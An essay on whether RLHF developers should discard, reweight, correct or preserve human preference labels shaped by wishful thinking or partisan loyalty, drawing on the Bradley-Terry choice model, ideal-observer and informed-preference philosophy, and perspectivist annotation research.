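# Whether AI systems that learn values should discard, reweight or preserve motivated human labels

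## What a motivated label is and what can be done with it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it to turn a language model, which by itself only continues a text, into an assistant that answers questions usefully. Such an assistant is one kind of value learner, which is a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or comparisons. The inference works only if people pick the answers they think are better. But people also pick answers because they want them to be true, or because they want others to see them endorse those answers. Researchers disagree about whether developers should remove these judgments, give them less weight, correct them, or keep them as information about the people who made them.

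### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the usual sequence for training an assistant. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on sample instructions and good replies until it answers in a conversational format. Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A preference label records which response a rater thought better. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single score for each response. Finally, they train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. A simple method is to generate many responses and train on the top scorers. The more common method is reinforcement learning, which shifts the assistant toward high-scoring responses and penalises it for drifting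 too far from where it began.

Raters judge only a small sample of responses, and the reward model scores the rest. Any pattern in the labels, wanted or not, can therefore affect the scores of responses that no rater saw.

A label records very little of a rater's thinking. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, Lambert notes that raters often mark their choice on a graded scale (Anthropic's early work used eight points), which developers then reduce to a binary signal. The winning response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect.

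### The choice formula and its view of error

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log logistic(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) over all the labels.

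The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a rater picks the response they value more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes the formula to cover demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off; comparing two options is the simplest case. At β = 0, the rater picks at random. As β grows, the chance that they pick the higher-scored response approaches 100%. With a score gap of 1, that chance is 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. (Writers on RLHF also use β for the strength of the penalty on drift, which is a different quantity.) Researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

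The formula allows only for random errors. Under it, raters err more often when two responses are close in value, but for any positive β they still pick the better one more than half the time. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every departure from a rater's real preferences as uniform noise, when many departures are systematic. Unlike random errors, systematic ones do not average out as labels accumulate. Suppose three raters in four pick a response that is worse by their own considered standards. No positive β describes these raters, and training at β = 1 will score the worse response about 1.1 points higher, because a three-to-one majority is most likely at that gap.

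A better estimate of β, the assumed level of human rationality, may correct for some biases but not for motivated ones. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people with a known bias navigating small grid worlds. They then inferred what those people wanted, once with β set to 1 and once with β fitted to calibration data. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments of a route. It did not help when they were too optimistic about the odds of good outcomes, which is the closest of these biases to believing what one hopes. These results concern demonstrated routes, so they apply only loosely to judgments of text. The experiments also showed that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner draws confident conclusions from poor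 choices.

### One label and five explanations for it

Suppose that a rater asks an assistant whether a recent minimum wage rise cost jobs. The rater supported the rise and hopes that it did not. Response A is a confident no. Response B is a summary of mixed evidence. The rater picks A. (An opponent of the rise who picks a confident yes would pose the same problem.)

Some research supports Response B. Lise and Nath's *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities*, revised in November 2025, finds that the increase in Minneapolis substantially reduced employment in restaurants, retail and health. By contrast, *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a review that put the estimates of many studies on a common scale.

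At least five things could lie behind the choice of A:

- An honest mistake: a wrong judgment that comes from missing information or limited skill and not from any stake in the answer. The rater skimmed B, say, or could not follow its account of the studies.
- A wish that A be true. The rater weighed the two responses and came away convinced that A was the better supported, because they wanted it to be.
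- Loyalty to a side. The rater may even suspect that B is more accurate, but A is what people on their side say.
- A real preference for A's emphasis. The rater understood both responses and wanted a direct answer, or thought that a good reply should keep low-paid workers in the foreground.
- No settled view. The rater had never thought about the matter and clicked on something because the task required a click.

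A label is motivated when what the rater wants to be true, or wants to be seen to believe, has shaped it more than the evidence has.

We can divide a label into a factual component, which depends on what the rater believes is true, and an evaluative component, which depends on what the rater cares about. Honest mistakes and wishful thinking both make the factual component less reliable. A preference for A's emphasis is purely evaluative. Loyalty is harder to classify, because a loyal rater may have accurate beliefs and give a label that misreports them, but supporting one's own side is also something a person can care about.

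*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. A rater with no settled view breaks the first assumption. The second can fail even with a careful rater, since "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who takes it to mean supportive might choose A every time, for a reason that has little to do with minimum wages.

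### What makes reasoning motivated

Discussions of how wishes affect reasoning usually start with *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods of thinking they consider most appropriate. A directional goal is a desire for a particular conclusion, and it leads people to use the methods most likely to deliver it. The directional kind of motivated reasoning is the one that matters for labels. Kunda's account fits the rater who hopes that A is true better than the one who picks A out of loyalty, because the loyal rater may not have reasoned about the evidence at all.

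In Kunda's account, a person searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and combines them into a case they think would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they would have used a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda adopts the term "illusion of objectivity" for this. If asked to explain their label, the hopeful rater would therefore give reasons they believe, so a comment box beside the label would not reveal the wish.

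Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a reasonable justification for it, and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. If she is right, motivated labels should cluster on questions where the evidence plausibly supports more than one answer. The minimum wage is an example, because anyone can cite real studies on either side. Developers will also find it hardest to show that a label is wrong on such questions.

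Kunda cites experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the information. Asking raters for reasons after they have read both responses may therefore be too late to reduce bias. Those experiments dealt with errors such as giving too much weight to first impressions, though, and Kunda reports other cases in which encouraging people to be accurate had no effect on bias or made it worse.

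In the 1970s, critics pointed out that supposed cases of motivated reasoning could have a purely cognitive explanation, because people may draw a convenient conclusion when it fits what they already believe. The rater may have read only studies that found no job losses, and would then find A more plausible even without wanting it to be true.

### Four treatments

Discarding means removing the suspect label, or every label from the suspect rater, from the training data. This loses little information if the rater had no settled view, but if the rater cared about A's emphasis, it removes their view of what a good answer looks like along with the error.

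To reweight is to keep the label but let it count for less. The formula offers a natural place to do this, since β need not be the same for every label. Horter and colleagues set it label by label:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is the estimated probability that bias influenced the label, θ is the value of D at which the discount takes hold, and k sets how steep the discount is. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. The estimate of D comes from a bias detector, which can be any person, rule or model that judges whether a label is distorted. The paper uses a language model, and its input includes the rater's chosen response as well as the question. In the minimum wage case, a detector that linked A with wishful thinking would discount the label of a rater who picked A and give close to full weight to that of a rater who picked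 B.

Lowering β in the formula for suspect labels can reverse which option scores higher. Suppose three suspect labels favor A and one trusted label favors B. If β is 1 for all four, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by 1.1. If β is 0.1 for the three suspect labels, B leads by about 1.6. But if β is 0.1 for all four, A's lead grows to 11, because only a huge gap would produce a three-to-one majority among very unreliable raters. In practice, other data and a short training run would limit this lead, but the reweighting still depends on having some labels that the developer trusts more than others.

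Correcting goes further and replaces the label with an estimate of what the rater would say if accurate and disinterested. For the hopeful rater, that is probably B. A finer correction would correct only the factual component, so that the training data favoured an answer with B's account of the evidence and A's concern for low-paid workers. One method builds known human biases into a model of how people choose, then infers the preference from the choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the inferred preference will be wrong if the model omits an important bias. Correction also assumes that the rater has an underlying true preference to recover. Horter and colleagues state this assumption openly, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go.

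The remaining option is to preserve the label as given, usually with a record of who gave it. A developer can use the record to model groups of raters separately, or to train the assistant to show that people disagree. Without the record, the label is treated as it would be in the ordinary pipeline, and A's score goes up for everyone. This approach is associated with perspectivism, the view that disagreement between annotators is often information that should be kept rather than averaged away.

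Ghafouri and colleagues also match treatments to causes. They would exclude or downweight labels that reflect no preference, redesign the task where it is at fault, and keep genuine preferences using methods that represent disagreement. Their tests for a genuine preference include whether it is stable over time, holds up when the wording changes, and agrees with the person's related attitudes. A committed supporter of the minimum wage who always picks the hopeful answer would probably pass all these tests. Testing for consistency can therefore help identify raters with no settled view, but it does little to distinguish wishes from values.

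Outsiders know little about which treatment the large developers use. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8* of his course, he still lists as open questions whether disagreement is noise or signal and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

### The dilemma

If the developer keeps the rater's label unchanged, training raises the score of A and of any features it shares with other answers that raters chose out of hope. The only shared feature may be agreement with the person asking, in which case the assistant can learn sycophancy, the habit of affirming a user's claim or self-image when the user needs correcting. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that pass easily from preference data to the final model, and mentions one relevant precaution, which is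 to have someone other than the author of the prompt label the responses.

A developer who changes the label replaces the rater's choice with a judgment about what the rater should have preferred. This corrects an error if the rater picked A over B because they hoped A was true. But if the rater picked A because they wanted the focus on low-paid workers, the developer has overruled one of the rater's values while believing the change fixed an error. The training data contain the same entry, A over B, in both cases.

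## The argument for correcting labels toward informed and disinterested judgment

A developer who corrects a label needs a standard for what the rater should have preferred. Philosophers have proposed asking what a person would say under conditions in which people judge well. This standard doesn't determine the answer in advance. The developer's own opinion would be the simplest standard, but the raters would then contribute nothing. Some of the philosophers wanted to know when to trust a moral judgment, and others wanted to know what is good for a person, given that people often want things that turn out badly for them.

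### Judges with no stake in the case

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them, including what each outcome is like for the people it affects. The observer has no interests or emotions directed at particular people or groups, reacts consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being.

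Each of these requirements removes a different defect. Complete knowledge removes ignorance. Vivid imagination helps someone who knows that a policy will eliminate 500 jobs but has little sense of what losing a job is like. The absence of particular interests and emotions removes favoritism toward oneself, one's friends or one's party.

No rater could qualify as Firth's observer. A year earlier, John Rawls had described a more attainable standard in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. His "competent moral judge" needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying willing to reconsider, and trying to allow for their own biases. They must be able to imagine each conflicting interest as their own, without judging its worth by their own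 preferences.

Competent people still judge badly in bad conditions, so Rawls also set conditions on the judgment. The judge must not risk punishment for the verdict or stand to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must reach the same verdict in similar cases. The verdict must not come from consciously applying a moral principle, because Rawls wanted to use these judgments to test principles.

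The hopeful rater in the minimum wage example, who picked the confident Response A over the mixed evidence in B, would probably fail the requirement of careful inquiry. If their own pay depended on the policy, they would also fail the requirement of having nothing to gain. But they could easily pass the test of certainty, since Kunda holds that people who reason toward a conclusion they want are sincerely convinced of it. The requirement that judges agree is more drastic. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest do not know, Rawls would count none of their verdicts. A developer who followed this rule would throw out the labels on the questions that divide raters most.

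He also insisted on defining competence by traits that help people know things, never by the verdicts they reach. Otherwise it would be circular to cite competent judges' agreement in support of a principle. He thought ideologies typically claim a monopoly on truth and justice for some race, class or institutional group. The bias detector that Horter and colleagues built is in tension with his rule about competence because its input includes the rater's verdict.

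### Wants with the mistakes removed

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly confronted all the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. It would remove desires based on false beliefs, as well as aversions formed from a few untypical experiences. Brandt wanted the process to add no values of its own, so that the surviving desires would still be the person's own.

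In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton changed the question from what a fully informed person would want to what that person would want their actual self to want. The informed self acts as an adviser who takes the actual person's situation into account. Railton imagined a traveler named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated, so milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie's own wants are a poor guide, because he would not be thirsty in the same way or make the same mistakes. He would, however, want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

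The economist John Harsanyi's distinction between manifest and true preferences comes closest to a method for correcting labels. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* defines manifest preferences as those that show in a person's behavior, which may reflect factual errors, careless reasoning, or strong emotions that temporarily hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to choosing well. Harsanyi wanted social policy to serve true preferences, but he also held that the final criterion of what is good for someone must be that person's own wants. On this view, to say that someone wants something bad for them is to say that it conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level.

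Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about other people's manifest preferences, and especially about their true ones. He also thought that true preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should count for nothing. A sadist may have all the facts and reason perfectly, so better information would not remove the sadism. Harsanyi excluded these preferences because utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward others, and goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help them hurt another.

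Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, starts from the same difficulty. A theory that counts only satisfied wants cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. Goodin proposes filtering preferences before they enter a collective decision. Rights restrict what a majority can do after everyone's preferences have been counted, which he thought was too late to protect the dignity of the people whom hostile preferences target. He also observed that people launder their own preferences, holding back in public decisions what they would act on in private. Raters may already do some of this when a developer asks them to judge for all users rather than for themselves.

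### Accuracy and disinterest as separate corrections

The standard of an "accurate and disinterested" rater combines two changes. Making a rater accurate changes what they believe. Making them disinterested removes their stake in the answer. A simple extension of the choice formula shows how differently these changes can affect a label. Suppose that the gap in value between A and B, as the rater sees it, is

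r(A) − r(B) = a·q + v

Here q is how much more accurate the rater thinks A is than B, a is how much accuracy matters to them, and v covers everything else they care about. Suppose a is 2, and hope has raised q to 0.5 when the evidence supports −0.5.

| | Chance of picking A if v = 0.4 | Chance of picking A if v = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label as given (q = 0.5) | 80% | 92% |
| Beliefs corrected (q = −0.5) | 35% | 60% |
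| Beliefs corrected and v set to 0 | 27% | 27% |

These figures use β = 1. Correcting the beliefs of the rater with v = 0.4 makes them more likely to choose B than A. The rater with v = 1.4 would probably still choose A after seeing all the evidence, so changing their label to B would misrepresent their informed judgment.

Setting v to zero overcorrects by making the two raters identical. It removes the wish to see one's own side win, but also the belief that a good answer should keep low-paid workers in the foreground. A developer who wants to remove only the wish has to split v again, and the label doesn't show how to do that.

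The two corrections can overlap. If hope caused the false belief, removing the hope might also remove the error, though it would not fix an honest mistake.

Disinterest also suits some questions better than others. It makes sense to ask for a judge with no stake in how the interests of low-paid workers are balanced against those of employers. But there is little reason to ask for one to decide whether a particular user wants a short or long answer, because the assistant needs to learn that user's own interest.

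Even where the judge should be disinterested, people with a stake have testimony to contribute. Rawls would not let a minimum wage worker decide a case about their own wages, but he required the judge to hear the worker. A court can have witnesses testify and a judge decide. A rating task gives both roles to one person and records a single click, so a developer who removes the label because the rater had a stake also loses the testimony.

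### Whether the informed self has authority

The most sustained criticism concerns the approach's reliance on the preferences of a fully informed person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the informed person must know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. Someone who has lived as both a monk and a gambler cannot also know what it is like to have known only the monastery. Living the lives one after another does not solve this, since memories of the earlier lives change how the later ones are experienced. If those memories are erased each time, nobody remembers all the lives when it is time to choose between them.

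The limits the theory removes may also be part of why a person cares about anything in particular. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A person comes to love certain people and projects partly because of limited time and a particular upbringing.

Connie Rosati made a related point in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People take in information from a point of view, and their temperament and concerns affect which facts move them. Having enough information about all their options at once may therefore not let them evaluate those options well, though we often think it would. A fully informed version of a person who keeps that person's point of view may fail to appreciate some of the options, but if the informed version gives up that point of view, it is unclear why the actual person should defer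 to it.

Full-information theories are appealing because they link a person's good to their own motivation. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that this link helps to avoid alienation, since people would have little reason to take an interest in a good that had nothing to do with what moves them. A heavily idealized self brings the problem back. A rater, for example, might learn that the system had recorded the opposite of their choice on behalf of a version of themselves they do not recognize.

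Railton's adviser is one reply, since the informed self only has to say what would be best for someone living the actual person's life, without having to enjoy that life. Sobel doubted that this was enough, because the adviser might see ordinary life much as a healthy person sees life after severe brain damage, and so give grim advice. Murphy drew the more radical conclusion that theories of well-being should drop the appeal to idealized information and return to people's actual desires.

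Idealization is easier to justify for facts than for values. The minimum wage either reduced employment or did not, and a well-informed person is more likely to get it right. For values, defenders of these theories usually make a stronger claim. According to a passage reproduced in *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Sobel's paper, they "think of the relevant response as constituting the relevant normative fact". On that view, there is no separate truth about value for the informed self to detect, so a defender needs some other reason to prefer the informed self's reaction to the actual self's.

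*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives examples that suggest a reason to correct labels toward informed judgment. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants a marriage she cannot have, and better information would let her respond to the one she would actually get. The same reasoning applies to a rater who wants an accurate answer and picks response A because it seems accurate. Telling the rater what the relevant studies found only shows them which response is accurate, so it does not replace their values with someone else's.

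The objections from Sobel and Rosati are therefore much stronger against some corrections than others. They concern a self who knows everything about every possible life. To judge A and B, a rater needs to read only a few pages on employment studies, which would not turn them into someone else. But many prompts are about more than the evidence. When a user wants advice on whether to leave a marriage or how to weigh faith against a career, the informed rater would have to know what very different lives are like, and the objections apply almost in full.

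### Simulating what informed voters would think

Political scientists have put a version of this idea into practice. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if all of them had been well informed. He used survey data in which interviewers had rated how much each respondent seemed to know about politics. His model allowed the influence of characteristics such as age, income, race and religion to vary with this rating. In simplified form:

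P(Republican vote) = Φ(K·(b·x) + (1 − K)·(c·x))

Here x lists a voter's characteristics and K measures how informed the voter is, from 0 to 1. The weights b describe how those characteristics affect the votes of fully informed people, the weights c do the same for completely uninformed people, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Bartels estimated both sets of weights, then set K to 1 for everyone and recalculated the votes.

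The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate moved by about ten percentage points. Many of these shifts, but not all, canceled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better in the actual elections than in the simulated ones, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels's results count against the common hope that uninformed voters' errors would cancel in a large electorate, much as random labeling errors do in a large dataset.

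Scott Althaus applied the method to opinions on policy, most fully in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). He measured knowledge by whether people answered factual questions correctly, rather than by an interviewer's impression. Simulated informed opinion typically differed from actual opinion by several percentage points, sometimes enough to change which side had a majority. The simulated opinion was more progressive on many social questions and more conservative on the reach of government, so the correction did not favor just one party.

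Critics object that the model attributes opinions to people who never held them. Suppose that 80% of poorly informed low-paid raters pick A, but only 55% of well-informed low-paid raters do. The model then gives a poorly informed low-paid rater a 55% chance of picking A, even though nobody has informed this rater. The figure comes from well-informed raters who resemble them in the characteristics the survey happened to record.

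Those other people may also differ in ways the survey missed. People who follow economic news may trust experts more, or have grown up in more political families. If such differences account for the gap between 80% and 55%, giving the first group the facts would change few minds. More control variables can reduce this problem but cannot rule it out. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, which avoid the imputation by giving a random sample of people balanced briefing materials, letting them discuss the issue, and asking for their opinions again. These polls cost far more per opinion than a regression, and the discussion may change people's views for reasons other than the information.

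The method has a more basic limitation for motivated labels, because it simulates how people would judge if they were better informed without correcting for their stake in the answer. These regressions therefore treat a well-informed partisan as a model of good judgment. Yet if Kunda is right that people need a reasonable justification for the conclusion they want, knowledge may make one easier to find. A developer who used well-informed raters as the standard could then replace crude wishful thinking with a more sophisticated kind.

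### What an AI system should aim at

Correcting labels toward informed judgment is one answer to the question of what an AI system should learn to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible answers: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and values.

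He gives three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, sometimes because they do not know the consequences. They also have preferences about how others should live, including malicious ones. And people who have had few opportunities may lower their expectations to match, so a system that learns from their choices will conclude that they want to be deprived. Using informed preferences addresses much of the first problem. It helps less with malice, for the reason that troubled Harsanyi, and facts alone may not raise the hopes of someone who has learned to expect little.

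Gabriel adds that aligning a system with informed preferences means applying "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences we observe, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical, and someone has to design the filter. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Economists and philosophers who correct preferences must decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances make a choice unreliable. They cannot settle either question from a ranking of options, so they rely on their own views about human flourishing and authenticity. Edelman and colleagues also note that such corrections can only exclude plainly distorted preferences, not identify what the person values.

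This problem is milder when correcting a label only means telling the rater what a well-run study found. Someone must judge which studies are good, but economists have standards for that, though they argue over how to apply them. The problem is more serious when someone decides that a rater's loyalty to trade unions is a distortion, because that is a judgment about the rater's values, not the quality of evidence.

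Gabriel favors values, understood as principles about what an AI system ought to do. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first settling which moral theory is true. He also warns that learning from human data does not avoid such choices, because developers would still have to decide whose behavior to learn from and whether to leave out people they consider manifestly unethical or unreasonable.

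Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences, corrected or not, as the target. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty, helpfulness or kindness, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. A preference label records only the decision, so a system that learned only that A won would have no basis for deciding whether to carry over A's directness or its concern for low-paid workers to a question about rent control.

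The weighing can also fail to produce a ranking. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. If a rating task forces a choice in such a case, the label shows a preference the rater does not have. No amount of information would reveal the correct label, because the rater's values do not determine one.

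On this account, labels are evidence about values, and some are better evidence than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that treat human errors as the result of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. This keeps part of the older ideal, since it links what people value to how they would act if they were more reflective and informed. An advantage is that it does not judge raters by their conclusions, but a motivated reasoner may spend a long time building a better case for what they hoped was true.

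Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the target should be standards suited to the system's role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant. Such a standard could require an accurate account of the minimum wage evidence even if most raters preferred a hopeful one. A developer could apply it without claiming to know what any rater truly wanted. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards, and people bring their hopes and loyalties to a negotiation too.

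## The perspectivist argument for keeping disagreement

Perspectivists particularly want to keep the verdicts on which competent judges split, which Rawls would have set aside. Their view grew out of a practical problem in machine learning. People who label the same item often disagree, and developers have usually kept the majority's answer and called it the ground truth.

### Against the single correct label

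Most of this practice assumes that every item has one correct interpretation. Aroyo and Welty (2015) called this assumption a myth in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked annotators which relation a medical sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence reported signs of a type of fibrosis in patients with severe kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents. Some annotators read it as saying that the agents cause the disease, and others that the disease is a side effect. Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed.

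Aroyo and Welty therefore proposed keeping the whole pattern of answers. They counted how many workers chose each relation and treated a sentence as clear if the answers clustered on one. In their experiments, the pattern stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. Workers agreed completely on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split on a sentence that said people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Their disagreement showed that this sentence was vague, since a reader has to infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus.

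These results concern what a sentence means. Aroyo and Welty concluded much more broadly that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus, but their experiments don't support this. People can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence says that a drug causes a disease, but the drug either causes it or doesn't. In the minimum wage example, raters may read Response B differently and want different things from an answer, but this doesn't change how many jobs the rise eliminated.

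Plank (2022) makes a narrower claim in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She accepts a single ground truth for questions such as what the capital of Italy is, but not for whether a comment is toxic. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025, reject ground truth more generally and write that it rests on a "positivistic fallacy".

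Perspectivists also differ on how long to keep the variation in labels. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a weak version of perspectivism, in which developers collect many opinions but reduce them to one label, and a strong version, in which they keep all the labels through training or testing. Only the strong version preserves labels in the sense used in this report. Its defenders claim that it makes models predict better, that it represents people more fairly, and that variation has value in itself. A motivated label may be worth keeping for one of these reasons but not another.

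### Better prediction

Cabitza and colleagues cite research in which hate speech detection improved when the model learned from every annotator's labels instead of the majority's. Plank adds that training only on items where annotators agree can make a model worse. The evidence is uneven, though. When Plank wrote, learning directly from unaggregated labels had shown more promise with images than with text. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports mixed evidence on whether telling a model about annotators' demographics helps.

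Plank found that most papers introducing methods that preserve annotator disagreement still tested them against a single gold label. Other researchers test how well a model predicts each annotator's answers, or the spread of answers across annotators. A model can do well on any of these tests by predicting people's answers, even when those answers are false.

Motivated labels may be quite easy to predict, because a rater who picks the hopeful answer about every policy they support is more predictable than one who clicks at random. Xu and Jurgens divide the sources of disagreement into systematic ones, which a model can learn, and random ones. They do not discuss wishful thinking, but a consistent bias toward one's own side would count as systematic. This is a reason to keep the hopeful rater's label in the dataset, but not to score Response A higher. Cabitza and colleagues also list as a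 benefit that models could learn typical human errors and use them to support decisions, so a developer might keep a wrong label as an example of such an error.

### Fair representation

Majority voting can produce labels that represent nobody very well. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the cases. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. Majority voting may also override the same people each time. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

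This concern is a reason not to discard motivated labels. People tend to have the strongest hopes about policies that affect them. A developer who dropped every rater with a stake in the minimum wage would exclude low-paid workers and their employers, and leave the question to people it hardly affects.

But representing raters fairly does not settle what the assistant should tell users. Suppose 100 raters choose between the confident no (A), the summary of mixed evidence (B) and a confident yes (C). Sixty supported the rise and 40 opposed it. In each group, 70% pick the answer they hope for and the rest pick B.

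| | A: no jobs lost | B: mixed evidence | C: jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Opponents | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| All raters | 42 | 30 | 28 |

If the developer keeps only the most popular answer, the assistant learns A. An assistant that answered in proportion to the labels would represent the raters faithfully, but it would give 70% of users a confident answer that the evidence does not support. An assistant that modeled the two camps separately could tell each camp what it hopes to hear. Fleisig and colleagues warn that personalization could support misinformation that a user already believes.

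Reporting the proportion of people who hold each view is more useful for a question such as how to weigh higher pay for most low-paid workers against lost jobs for some of them. An assistant that did this would give users accurate information about a conflict of values. Perspectivist research offers little guidance on which questions to treat this way. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness studies in the field report gaps between groups without specifying which outcomes would count as fair.

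### Variation as an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) write in *Position* that language researchers first treated variation in human labels as noise and later as a signal that could improve models. They argue that developers should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. If they are right, developers have a reason to preserve variation even when it does not improve prediction, and despite the extra cost that the paper acknowledges.

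One of Xu and colleagues' examples closely resembles the minimum wage case. Two annotators compare responses to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One chooses the response that answers no, and the other chooses the response that calls the matter an open question. Xu and colleagues present this as legitimate variation. It may well be, but the labels don't show whether the annotator who chose the confident no valued directness or wanted the answer to be no. The format may also have influenced that choice, since Xu and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons tend to favor assertive responses.

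Perspectivists use courts as their model for cases that require a single decision. When judges disagree, the court issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissents, which later judges can use. An AI assistant could similarly give one answer and explain the reasoning behind others.

The argument works best when variation comes from different values. But two raters might care equally about low-paid workers and know the same studies, yet disagree because one campaigned for the rise, the other campaigned against it, and each picks the answer that would prove them right. If a new study persuaded both to pick B, their disagreement would disappear, and it is hard to see what would be lost. Anyone who valued variation regardless of its source would have to regret that. Xu and colleagues avoid this conclusion by restricting their claim to legitimate variation. However, they do not discuss whether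 wishful judgments are legitimate, so their claim cannot settle whether to keep them.

### What a wish reveals about values

A wishful label can still contain information about what the rater cares about. The hopeful rater hopes that the rise caused no job losses. Someone indifferent to job losses would be less likely to hope for this, so the wish suggests that the rater cares about jobs. But that concern is a reason to prefer B, because someone who cares whether low-paid workers keep their jobs needs to know if a policy is putting them out of work.

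Training on the label teaches the reward model that confident denials of job losses are good answers, but it doesn't convey the labeller's concern that job losses are bad.

What a rater wishes were true is also weak evidence of the rater's values. An opponent who picks a confident yes may care as much about the same workers, while a supporter may mainly want to see a rival party embarrassed. A developer could learn more by asking raters what they hope is true and storing the answer beside the label. The loyal rater's choice reveals a value more directly, but if the task asked which response was more accurate, that value doesn't answer the question.

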